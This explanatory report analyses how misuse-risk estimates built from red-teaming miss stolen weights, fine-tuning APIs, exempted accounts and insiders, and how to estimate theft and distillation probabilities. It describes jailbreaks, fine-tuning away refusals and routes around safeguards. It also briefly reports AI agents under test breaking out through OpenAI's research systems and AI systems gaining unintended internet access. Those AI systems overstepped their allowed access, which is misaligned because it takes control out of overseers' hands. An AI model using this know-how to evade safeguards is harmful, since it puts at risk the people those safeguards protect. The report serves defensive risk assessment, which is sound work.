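# Weight theft and fine-tuning access in estimates of AI misuse risk

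## How a safeguard-based risk estimate is built and what it takes for granted

Some of the abilities that make large AI models useful for writing software, analysing data and solving scientific problems could also help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Developers therefore put safeguards around their models and, before a release, try to estimate how much risk of deliberate misuse remains with those safeguards working. They usually hire people to try to get harmful help from the protected service, and record how much effort it takes. The resulting estimate covers people who use that service, but not someone who runs a stolen copy of the model on private computers or a customer who has retrained the model to behave differently.

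A model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer produces by training on large amounts of data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run and alter the model without the developer. Meta and DeepSeek publish the weights of some models, known as open-weight models, for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through a chat application or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers.

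Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harm, and developers of closed models usually combine several. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate programs that scan text, block harmful requests and harmful answers. Staff monitor use of the service for signs of abuse and ban the accounts of users who persist. Bengio and colleagues divide safeguards by where they operate. Refusal training changes the weights, so it is part of any copy of the model, while classifiers, monitoring and bans run on the developer's systems and are not included in a file of weights.

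A jailbreak is an input that gets a safeguarded model to answer a request it should refuse. Some jailbreaks hide the request in Morse code or in a language that is rare in the training data, and others split a task into pieces that each look harmless. Many leading models now resist most well-known jailbreaks, but attackers keep finding new ones. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts.

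Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, which changes its behaviour. Developers use it to train a model to refuse certain requests, and anyone else who can fine-tune the model can use it to remove those refusals. That includes anyone who holds the weights and sometimes ordinary customers, because some developers sell a fine-tuning API, a service through which customers retrain a model without receiving its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke down the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20.

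Residual misuse risk is the expected harm from misuse that remains after a developer has applied safeguards. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm times its probability, added up. A safeguard-based estimate is a figure or rating for this risk that a developer derives from tests of the deployed service. Some of the harm would happen without the model, and a careful estimate subtracts it. The remainder is the uplift, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They want safety evaluations to centre on uplift. A model that only repeats what a search engine would return just as fast provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

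In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out a complete method for making an estimate of this kind. They work at Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), the research programme MATS, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's short summary of the work, presents the method as one of several options. The full paper is still the best place to look for hidden assumptions, because it gives the equations and lists the evidence for each claim.

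### Measuring the delay

To build the estimate, experts on the threat first list the requests an attacker would need to make along a particular path to harm, covering each stage in roughly the proportions a real attacker would. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but has to show that the safeguards block the substitutes as thoroughly as the originals.

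Next a red team, a group the developer pays to defeat the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. Clymer and colleagues deliberately give the testers an easier job than a real attacker would have. Testers may rephrase a request, split it into parts, start with the requests that look easiest, buy jailbreaks on black markets and resubmit an answer until it scores well. Contractors earn a bonus for success, and members of the public can join through a bounty programme that pays only for success. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, since a shareholder gains from a launch. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve relating time spent evading safeguards to requests fulfilled.

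The developer bans no accounts during the main test, because constant bans would keep testers from looking for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. Instead, it tells a tester when a ban would have occurred and adds time to that tester's record. It decides how much time to add by running another test, in which different people try to get past the identity checks a banned user would face when opening a new account. Experts then adjust the result for tricks that testers cannot try because they are illegal.

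The developer then fits one smooth trend to all these curves and extrapolates it to estimate how many extra days an attacker would need to make a given number of harmful requests. This delay is the only input to the risk calculation that comes from testing the safeguards, and it is based entirely on time people spent attacking the protected service.

### From delay to expected harm

A delay reduces harm because people give up. Clymer and colleagues build their uplift model on that idea. They restrict it to novices, whom they define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count as an attempt only an effort of more than two weeks. Their definitions refer to "PPP synthesis", and PPP commonly stands for potential pandemic pathogen, so the authors evidently had a biological threat in mind while writing a general method. The model needs these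 inputs:

- a, the number of attempts that experts expect in a year
- D, the average damage from a successful attempt, in deaths, money or another unit
- f(t), the distribution of persistence, which gives the share of attackers who would invest t days
- p_none(t), the chance of success after t days if nobody has deployed an AI assistant
- p_pre(t), the chance of success after t days with a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that answers every request
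- Q, the number of harmful requests per day that an attacker would make of that unprotected model
- E(r), the total time an attacker loses to evading safeguards while getting r requests answered

Experts judge the first four. Tests of the model's dangerous abilities inform p_pre and Q, and the red team supplies E(r). The four equations, as printed, are:

(1) U = R_post − R_none

(2) R_none = a × D × ∫ p_pre(t) f(t) dt

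(3) R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

R is expected harm per year. Equation 1 defines the uplift U as the harm with the safeguarded assistant in the world minus the harm without any assistant. Equation 3 first multiplies the share of attackers who would persist for t days by their chance of success after t days, and adds up the results over every possible t. This sum is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying it by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives expected harm.

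Equation 4 accounts for the safeguards. An attacker who wants r answers and gets Q of them a day needs r/Q days with the unprotected model. With safeguards, the same answers take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. Under the equation, the attacker has the same chance of success at this later date as the unprotected model would have provided at the earlier one. In this calculation, safeguards therefore delay an attacker's answers without making them worse. E(r) is a random variable because testers differ in skill and luck, so an analyst has to evaluate the equation for a range of evasion times and average the results.

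Equation 2 cannot be right as printed. R_none is the harm in a world without the assistant, and Clymer and colleagues describe it that way in their prose, where the developer starts by estimating the existing level of risk on the supposition that nobody has deployed the assistant. They define p_none for exactly this purpose and then use it in no equation. The printed formula contains p_pre instead, the curve for the unprotected assistant. The consequences are odd. Evasion time is never negative, and extra days never lower an attacker's chances, so p_post can never be higher than p_pre. Equation 1 would then return zero or a negative number for every model anyone could build. An assistant with no working safeguards at all would score an uplift of exactly zero. Putting p_none where p_pre stands brings the equation into line with the prose:

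R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

Anyone who copies the formulas from the paper into a spreadsheet should make the same substitution.

### An example with numbers

As an example with invented figures, suppose that 100 people a year attempt some large-scale harm and that each needs answers to 100 requests. Without safeguards, each could get five answers a day, so the work would take 20 days. The red team finds that evading the safeguards for 100 requests adds 40 days, for a total of 60. Of the 100 attackers, 80 would persist for 20 days and 4 would persist for 60. An attacker who gets all the answers has a one in ten chance of succeeding. Anyone who stops early or lacks the model fails.

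Without safeguards, 80 attackers finish and 8 succeed on average, so the expected harm is 8D a year. With safeguards, 4 finish and 0.4 succeed on average, so the expected harm is 0.4D a year, a 95% reduction in risk. Because nobody in the example succeeds without the model, R_none is zero and the uplift equals the risk. If attackers caused 0.1D a year without the model, the safeguards would cut the uplift from 7.9D to 0.3D, a similar reduction of about 96%. Equation 2 as printed would give an uplift of 0.4D − 8D = −7.6D, wrongly implying that the assistant prevents attacks.

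The 40 days come from a test, but the 80 and the 4 come from expert judgement about how long would-be mass murderers or saboteurs persist, for which there is little direct evidence. If 8 of the 100 rather than 4 would last 60 days, the same safeguards would remove 90% of the risk, and the remaining risk would double. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution about conclusions that are sensitive to its details. They also say the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or that an attacker could cause within days.

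Now suppose that all 100 attackers have a copy of the weights. They can fine-tune away the refusals, no classifier screens their requests, and nobody can ban them. For them, E(r) is zero for any number of requests, and equation 4 reduces to p_post(r/Q) = p_pre(r/Q), so the curves with and without safeguards are the same. The work takes 20 days again, 80 attackers finish, and the expected harm returns to 8D, which erases the entire 95% reduction. The red team's measurement of 40 days is still correct for the public service.

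Zero is a simplification, since the holder of a copy has to own or rent computers and get the model running. But this setup does not have to be repeated for each harmful request. The return to 8D applies only if the copy reaches everybody. If one thief keeps the weights private, one attacker moves from the 60-day schedule to the 20-day schedule and the other 99 stay where they were. How many people end up with a copy therefore matters as much as whether anyone takes one, and a complete estimate has to weight each case by its probability.

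Theft also affects inputs that seem unrelated to the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the equations. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make each one conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year, a, is fixed. A freely circulating copy might attract people who would never have tried against a guarded service, which would raise a. Another is that attempts are independent, but a leak would raise every attacker's chances at the same time. Correlation between attempts does not change expected harm, but it does change the probability of a very bad year, which would matter to a developer with a limit on catastrophic outcomes.

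The curve p_pre may also need to change. It is measured on a helpful-only model, which answers everything but has no special training for the harmful task. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model for that task, and the result may be more useful to them than the model the developer tested. p_pre is therefore a fair upper limit on what an attacker could get from a service that doesn't let customers fine-tune, but it is closer to a lower limit for a stolen copy.

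### Where the safety case depends on the service

The uplift calculation is one part of a longer argument by Clymer and colleagues that the assistant, given its safeguards, does not raise risk in some class of harms above a threshold. The argument rests on three claims: the assistant can raise that risk through only one pathway; risk through that pathway stays under the threshold if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows certain procedures; and the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues consider only measures on an AI assistant's API and do not mention weight theft, insiders or fine-tuning by customers. Their argument still depends, at several points, on attackers having to go through the tested service.

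The assumption that nobody steals the weights comes from the choice of attacker. A red team of skilled contractors can plausibly do at least as well as a lone novice with under $30,000, which is what the argument requires. But it cannot stand in for an intelligence service or an organised criminal group, and the people most able to steal weights are not novices. A novice acting alone cannot steal weights, so an estimate about such novices may leave theft out. Once somebody else has stolen the weights and put them on the internet, however, the estimate has to account for theft, because a novice can easily afford to download them.

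The claim about a single pathway has a similar gap. In the summary of the argument, Clymer and colleagues write that the assistant can pose the risk in question only by helping novices along one pathway. The full version of the claim omits the word "novice". The supporting evidence is expert assessment of tests of the model's dangerous abilities. Such tests can show that a model is useful for one kind of attack and useless for another, but not who will have access to the model or by what means. A better-funded attacker with a stolen copy might follow the same pathway, or a different one that the experts judged out of reach for novices.

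The third claim, that safeguards will stay in place, rests on the developer's commitment to its own procedures and on a judgement that no actor outside the developer seems likely to be "motivated and capable of removing safeguards". That judgement is all the argument contains on the security of the model, and no test, probability or description of defences accompanies it. It also doesn't cover people inside the developer. Its view of motivation is hard to reconcile with Bengio and colleagues, who write that closed weights attract everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and on average belong to more capable models than published weights do.

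The claim also fails to cover stolen copies of the model. This is easy to miss because, on its most natural reading, the claim seems to be about someone switching off the safeguards on the live service, and it stays true after a theft. The classifiers still scan every customer's requests and the refusal training still works; only the thief's copy lacks these safeguards. An auditor inspecting the service would find them all in place, so an assessor could sign off the claim in good faith after the weights had been stolen. To close the gap, a developer would have to add a claim that nobody can use the model's abilities except through the service that the red team tested, and support it with separate evidence about security, staff and customer access.

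The developer's last resort, restricting access to the assistant, fails for the same reason. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken after release, because many more people will be looking for ways around them. They worry most about a universal jailbreak, a method for turning any refused question into one the model will answer as fully as if it had no safeguards. The red team therefore keeps working during deployment. If the estimate approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or, in the extreme case, restrict access.

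To check that responding within a month is fast enough, the authors simulate a release in which a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. Attackers then advance as fast as they would with an unprotected model, and those already partway through an attempt keep the progress they have made. In this example, risk crosses the threshold after three months, so a developer who responds within one month acts in time. The authors acknowledge that they chose the one-month figure arbitrarily, and the three-month figure follows from their example settings.

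This simulation is the closest the paper comes to modelling weight theft, since a universal jailbreak helps attackers roughly as much as having the weights would. But the developer can stop a jailbreak from working by patching the model, tightening the classifiers or closing the service, and none of these affects a copy on someone else's computers. In the simulation, if the developer does nothing, risk rises and settles at a higher level. After a leak, risk would follow that path whatever the developer did to its own service. The developer might also be slower to notice the problem, because its red team and monitoring cover the service, where the copy leaves no trace.

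Fine-tuning and special accounts raise a milder form of the problem, which a developer would catch by applying the rules of Clymer and colleagues. They require that red-team members have at least as much access to the model as real attackers will have. Their testers can submit any text they like, but fine-tuning is not on their list of permitted methods. A developer that sells a fine-tuning API but tests with text alone breaks the access rule, and its E(r) is too high for any attacker who becomes a fine-tuning customer.

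The rule on comparable safeguards works in the same way. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in deployment. But developers exempt some users from part of the blocking, such as vetted customers, testers and contractors with a legitimate need for sensitive answers. An appendix describes giving verified university virologists access to certain abilities as a way to keep those abilities from everyone else. The restriction does that, but the equations contain one E(r) for all attackers, and the evasion time may be close to zero for a verified virologist or someone who takes over a virologist's account.

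An assessor can look for such conditions by taking each input in turn and asking who would have a different value. E(r) should come first, because safeguards lower the risk estimate only through it. Anyone who does not face every safeguard that the red team faced has a lower E(r) than the one in the estimate. The values of a and f(t) describe novices and may not fit a criminal group or a state, and p_pre is based on attackers using the model as the developer trained it. D can also differ, because a more competent attacker may do more damage per success. Developers differ in how fully they write down these conditions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, counts misuse of exfiltrated models (those copied out without permission) as part of misuse risk.

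### The safeguards that survive each route

Someone routes around the safeguards when they use a model's abilities without facing all the safeguards that the developer tested. Examples are a customer with a fine-tuned version, an exempted user, an insider with a copy of the weights, and a thief who has stolen them. A jailbreak doesn't count, because the jailbreaker still faces every safeguard and has to defeat each one.

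How much protection remains on each route depends largely on how a measure works. Clymer and colleagues distinguish measures that gate a model's abilities from measures that shape them. Refusal training, classifiers and bans are gates, which keep users from dangerous knowledge that is still in the weights. Shaping either filters the training data so that the model never learns the knowledge, or tries to erase it after training, which is called unlearning. In the equations, gates lengthen E(r) and shaping lowers p_pre. Theft sets E(r) to zero but doesn't change p_pre at first, so successful shaping still protects after a theft.

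Filtering dangerous material out of the training data protects a copied model only to the extent that whoever holds the copy cannot train the knowledge back in. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering resists harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it reduces some useful abilities and works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, has proved fragile. Because filtering has to happen before training, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to retrain it from scratch to use this method.

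Measures outside the model, such as better defences for power grids or hospitals, also remain effective if the model is stolen. They lower the chance that an attack succeeds, or the damage if it does, whether the attacker used the service or a stolen copy. Clymer and colleagues leave these measures out of their main argument but note that their equations can include them through D and the success curves.

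The safeguards that remain depend on the route of access. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples may remove the model's refusals, but the customized model still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can scan the traffic, refuse suspicious training data and close the account. Classifiers help only if the developer runs them on customers' fine-tuned versions. Users with an exemption also stay on the developer's service, but the developer has deliberately lifted some of the blocking for their accounts. The main remaining safeguards are identity checks, logging and the power to withdraw the exemption. Some testers and staff use helpful-only models, which have had no refusal training.

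Once a copy of the weights is outside the company, the developer can no longer control access to it. Insiders and outside thieves get copies in different ways, which matters for estimating how likely each kind of theft is. An insider may already have permission to read the files, so security against outsiders does little. An insider may also be able to pick a helpful-only version. After the copy is out, though, the two cases are nearly the same. The table lists the service's safeguards, and its last column gives the evasion time to enter in equation 4 for each one.

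| Route | Refusal training | Classifiers and monitoring | Account bans | Developer's power to patch or cut off access | Evasion time E(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak on the public service | Works until the attacker beats it | Work until the attacker beats them | Work, at the cost of a new account each time | Full | The red team's figure (40 days in the example) |
| Fine-tuning API | Weak or absent in the customer's version | Work if the developer runs them on fine-tuned versions | Work | Full | Below the red team's figure unless testers could fine-tune |
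| Exempted account | Usually works; absent if the account reaches a helpful-only model | Some blocking off; logging may continue | Work, if the developer notices the abuse | Full | Near zero for whatever the exemption covers |
| Insider copy | The holder can remove it; absent from a helpful-only copy | Absent | Absent | None over the copy | Zero, after a one-off set-up cost |
| Stolen weights | The holder can remove it | Absent | Absent | None over the copy | Zero, after a one-off set-up cost |

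## Estimating the chance that outsiders take the model

Someone with a stolen copy of the weights spends no time evading safeguards. Estimating the risk from this route requires the probability that an outsider gets a copy, which red-teaming cannot supply. Outsiders are people with no job, contract or special account at the developer. Employees and contractors start with some access, so their chances need to be estimated separately.

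An assessor first lists the kinds of attacker who might want the weights and the security measures that protect the weights. For each kind of attacker, the assessor estimates how many serious attempts it would make per year and what fraction would succeed. Multiplying the two gives a yearly rate of theft, which a short formula converts into a probability for the period the estimate covers.

### Attackers, defences and a yearly rate

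Weights are expensive to produce, but a thief can use them cheaply. The American research organisation RAND (2024) put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

Opportunists scan the internet for badly defended systems and take whatever they find. Criminal groups look for data they can sell or hold to ransom. Corporate spies want a competitor's technology, and states may want it too, with bigger budgets and more patience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes recent attackers like these who misused the company's Claude models. One suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system.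 AI systems may belong on the list too. In July 2026, AI agents under test moved through OpenAI's own research systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026).

An estimate should describe security control by control, because each control makes a particular part of the attacker's job harder. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, lists ten. A second employee has to approve access to the weights. Staff computers run only software that the company has approved. Sensitive systems block requests from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials, and limit how fast data can leave.

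A limit on outbound bandwidth matters because frontier weights take up terabytes. RAND counts their size as an advantage for defenders, who can more easily notice a large copy leaving. But size alone gives little protection. The criminals that Anthropic describes took more than a terabyte from one technology provider. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. An assessor therefore has to know the actual limit, and whether anyone would notice the transfer before it finished.

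The next table shows the calculation for a single laboratory. All its figures are invented.

| Attacker | Serious attempts per year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Thefts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 20 | 0.01% | 0.002 |
| Criminal groups | 2 | 0.5% | 0.010 |
| Corporate spies | 0.5 | 2% | 0.010 |
| States | 0.4 | 20% | 0.080 |
| All outsiders | | | 0.102 |

The total, 0.102 thefts a year, is the rate h. If thefts happen at random at that rate, the probability of at least one theft in T years is

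P = 1 − exp(−hT)

The term exp(−hT) is the chance that outsiders do not take the model during time T. In the example, the chance that they do is 9.7% over one year and 14.2% over 18 months. An expert who prefers to give a yearly probability p can convert it to a rate with h = −ln(1 − p). The rate and the probability are almost equal when small, so 8% a year becomes a rate of 0.083, but 50% becomes 0.69.

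States account for nearly four fifths of the total in this example. If the assessor leaves them out, the 18-month figure falls from 14.2% to 3.2%, although the laboratory is just as secure. Choosing which attackers to include can therefore change the result more than any refinement of the other rows.

The formula assumes a constant rate, but there are reasons to expect it to rise. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the document of that name, lists three that Anthropic gives. Developers keep adding computing sites whose operators differ in how mature their security is. Models improve faster than defences do, which helps motivated attackers. And as developers close other ways of extracting a model's abilities, theft becomes relatively more attractive. To handle a changing rate, the assessor multiplies the rate in each part of the period by the length of that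 part, then uses the sum in place of hT. If the rate in the example doubled after the first year, the sum over 18 months would be 0.204 and the probability about 18%.

T should start when the developer has a file of weights worth stealing, which may be well before the public release. Some models are never released. The newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes Model 2, an internal system that is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and that Anthropic intends to keep for its own use. A thief could take Model 2 on any day that the file exists, even if it is never publicly deployed.

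Experts will often disagree about h by a factor of ten or more, and the estimate then depends on whether the assessor averages their rates or their probabilities. Suppose one expert puts the rate at 0.01 a year and another at 0.5. Over 18 months their probabilities are 1.5% and 53%, which average 27%. Averaging the rates first and then applying the formula gives 32%. An assessor who gives both experts equal credence should average the probabilities, because only one of the two rates can be right.

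### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The four kinds of attacker in the table are broad, and two assessors could mean quite different things by "criminal group" or "good security". RAND's 2024 report provides a common vocabulary. It sorts cyber operations by resources and skills into five classes, called operational capacities, and describes five matching security levels. Defences at each level would probably hold against the class with the same number.

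| Number | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those services |

Corporate spies mostly belong in the third class of attacker. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so a well-funded criminal group may fall between two of them. For each security level, its report also proposes a benchmark set of measures that would roughly achieve it. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number of distinct ways to attack at 38 in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

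The scale helps to fill in the third column of the invented table. If a laboratory has actually reached Level 3, the chance of success should be small for classes 1 to 3 and larger for classes 4 and 5. But the level doesn't give a percentage for "probably" or the number of attackers who will try. Developers also have their own scales with similar numbers. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 excludes state attackers with the most advanced methods from its scope, and an assessor should compare the measures themselves before treating it as equivalent to RAND's Level 3.

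RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since applied the top level of the scale to the buildings where a developer runs finished models. Its design separates systems strictly, uses one-way data links, and keeps components small enough for engineers to verify mathematically. The design also limits connectivity and keeps the software fixed, which are serious drawbacks for a business that sells its models online. The 2024 report had already named the need for constant availability as an obstacle to isolating the weights.

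The other extension, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines what it would take to protect the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. It renames the original levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and adds insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) on top of them. A developer might reasonably hold its weights at WSL4 and its techniques at ISL2 if it judges the weights the more likely target. Comparing claims from 2024 and 2026 therefore requires checking whether a level refers to weights or techniques.

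Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal insights, six more than the count for weights, but the two lists cover different assets. The study's participants rated approaches through people, such as drawing information out of employees in conversation, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. This finding doesn't transfer directly to weights, because a person can memorize a technique but not a terabyte of weights. It still matters for estimates about outsiders, because it suggests that an assessor who ranks attackers only by hacking skill will underrate some of them.

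Stolen techniques also lower the barrier of training costs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A thief who has only the techniques still needs data, computers and time to train a model, so the theft of techniques belongs on a separate line of the estimate.

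### Three sources for the numbers

An assessor can use the scale to decide which attackers to consider, then estimate the rates from breaches at other organisations, expert judgement of individual attacks, and forecasts.

Breach records are attractive because they count events that happened. The assessor picks organisations that guard something of similar value, counts the known thefts k over N organisation-years, and corrects for d, the share of thefts that become public:

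h = k / (N × d)

As an invented example, if 100 companies had 12 known thefts over ten years, and half of all thefts became public, the estimated rate would be 12 / (1,000 × 0.5), or 0.024 thefts per company per year. The estimate depends heavily on which organisations are included. Banks, chip designers and defence contractors guard valuable secrets, but they differ from AI laboratories in their habits and in who wants to steal from them.

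Published case studies rarely allow this calculation because they do not give the number of companies from which the cases were drawn. Anthropic, for example, says that it selected its cases as the most notable and novel ones. Such cases are more useful for estimating the chance that an attempt succeeds and how little time a defender has. One attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another theft, from an enterprise software company, the attacker went from first access to copying data in bulk within hours.

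Expert judgement of individual attacks bears more directly on model weights. RAND interviewed 32 people: 6 government specialists in information security, 6 from the wider security industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, 4 independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and 2 specialists in insider threats. RAND kept an attack on its list if it found evidence of its real-world use. It also kept attacks that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

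The experts then scored how feasible each attack would be for each of the five classes. RAND showed them the draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could debate the scores. The published scores are a rough, rounded average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. If a score drew no comment, the experts may have agreed with it, or few of them may have reviewed it.

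These scores rate the ability of a class of attacker to carry out an attack. To estimate the probability of theft, an assessor also has to supply the number of attempts per year. Combining scores for different attacks is harder. Suppose an assessor has turned the scores into percentages, and an attacker has ten possible ways in, each with a 10% chance of working. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they all depend on the same weakness, so that either all work or none does, the chance is 10%. The ten percentages are consistent with both answers, and the true chance is probably somewhere between them, since a careless security team tends to leave several weaknesses.

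Feasibility scores from 2024 may also be too low for the weaker classes of attacker. Anthropic argues that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individual hackers. It reports that a hacktivist, several financially motivated criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns against many victims, which it believes would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic sees only the attackers who used its own product, and defenders also have access to AI, so it is unclear how much the scores should rise. An assessor who starts from the 2024 scores could move each class up one step to see how much the total changes.

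Forecasts combine everything, including the attacker's motives and the defender's reactions, into a single number. When the event is a secret theft, however, whoever later judges whether the forecast came true has only public information. Forecasters who answer the question "will a theft be publicly confirmed this year?" are therefore estimating h × d, the rate of theft (h) times the share of thefts that become public (d). If they say 5% and half of all thefts become public, the rate of actual theft is about 10%. A question about all thefts, confirmed or not, would cover the right event but give forecasters no feedback on whether they were right.

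Forecasters can also multiply a chain of smaller probabilities. Anthropic's August 2026 report does this for novel biological weapons. In thezvi's account, it puts the chance that a given group makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the high ends gives a result 400 times larger than multiplying the low ends. A chain for weight theft would have the same problem, and publishing only the middle of the range would be a mistake. Such a chain is still useful because critics can dispute individual steps, and thezvi thinks several of Anthropic's estimates are too low.

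Breach records are best used to estimate how often serious attackers try to steal the model, and scores for individual attacks to estimate how often they get through this laboratory's defences. A forecast then serves as a check on the product of these two estimates. If the forecast differs from the product by a factor of ten, the final estimate should cover the full range between them.

### What a record without thefts would prove

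Past leaks complicate a simpler argument that developers might offer, that nobody has ever stolen a frontier model. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both developers had already shared the model with selected outsiders, so neither leak proves that somebody broke into a laboratory. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at Anthropic's suppliers obtained a key in April 2026 that let them use its models, but they did not reach any weights.

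Suppose an assessor searches the public record up to late 2026, sets the two leaks aside, and finds no confirmed theft by outsiders. The strength of that evidence depends on how many laboratory-years it covers. A laboratory-year is one laboratory holding frontier weights for one year, so five laboratories over four years make 20. If the true rate is h, the chance of seeing no theft in 20 laboratory-years is exp(−20h). To find the highest rate that fits the record at 95% confidence, the assessor sets this chance to 5%:

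exp(−20h) = 0.05, so h = 3.0 / 20 = 0.15

Even at a theft rate of 15% a year, a record with no thefts would occur one time in twenty. At that rate, the probability of a theft during an 18-month deployment is 20%.

The calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. If only a share d does, the chance of no publicly known thefts becomes exp(−20hd). If half of thefts become public, the upper limit doubles to 0.30 a year, which means a 36% probability of theft over 18 months. For a theft to become public, the victim has to notice it and then disclose it. If victims notice 70% of thefts and disclose 70% of those, about half become public.

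There is some evidence on how well laboratories notice problems in their own systems, though none of it concerns theft. According to thezvi, AI systems in Anthropic's tests had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and the company found out only in a later review of its records. The systems that hold weights have their own monitoring, so this may be weak evidence about them. Still, an assessor who sets d close to 1 should have evidence for it, such as the results of exercises in which a friendly team tries to take the weights unnoticed.

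The upper limit also depends on what counts as a theft. If the assessor counts one of the two leaks that RAND mentions, over the same 20 laboratory-years, the limit rises from 15% to about 24% a year, and counting both raises it to about 31%. The assessor can reasonably leave the leaks out of an estimate of break-ins, as long as the part of the estimate on people who already have access includes them.

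The best guess for the theft rate is lower than the upper limit. Someone who considered all rates equally plausible beforehand and then saw 20 laboratory-years with no reported theft would expect a rate of 1/20, or 5% a year. If half of thefts were detected, the expected rate would be 10%. Such a record rules out very high rates, such as one theft every other year at each laboratory when victims report most thefts, but it cannot distinguish 1% from 10%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% a year would take about 300 laboratory-years with no reported theft, or 600 if half of thefts stay hidden.

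Laboratory-years also differ from one another. Earlier models were less capable, and fewer people had a reason to steal them. Security may have improved since, while attackers have gained better tools. A theft from last month may not be discovered until next year, so the record is least complete for the most recent period, which is also the most relevant. For these reasons, a record with no known thefts is best used as an upper limit on estimates from other sources.

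### Distillation as partial copying

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many requests and trains another model on the answers. No level of security for the stored weights prevents this. RAND's 2024 report included mimicry of the weights in its scope, alongside theft and copying.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, and described one network of intermediaries that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes distillation among seven areas of harm. One of its distillation cases targeted a model in the company's most capable classes, Fable or Mythos. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping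 competitors from copying it, and its accusations are hard for outsiders to check.

According to Anthropic, distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Only refusals in the collected answers could carry over, and a copier has good reason to delete them before training. The copier may add its own safeguards, but these give little protection if it publishes the new model's weights.

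Anthropic's August 2026 report, as quoted by thezvi, defines a distillation attack as the systematic and unauthorised collection of a model's outputs to train a separate model, by someone who gets around controls such as regional restrictions. According to the summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an attack counts as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and training on them produces a real improvement on tests of multi-step tasks in coding, cyber-offence or biology.

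The volume requirement of 10,000 transcripts is low compared with the alleged campaigns. Even at 100 exchanges per transcript, 13 million exchanges would make 130,000 transcripts, 13 times the requirement. A network of 20,000 accounts could collect 10,000 transcripts if half the accounts contributed one each, so a per-account limit would not stop it. The improvement requirement is harder to judge from outside because only the copier can test the copy.

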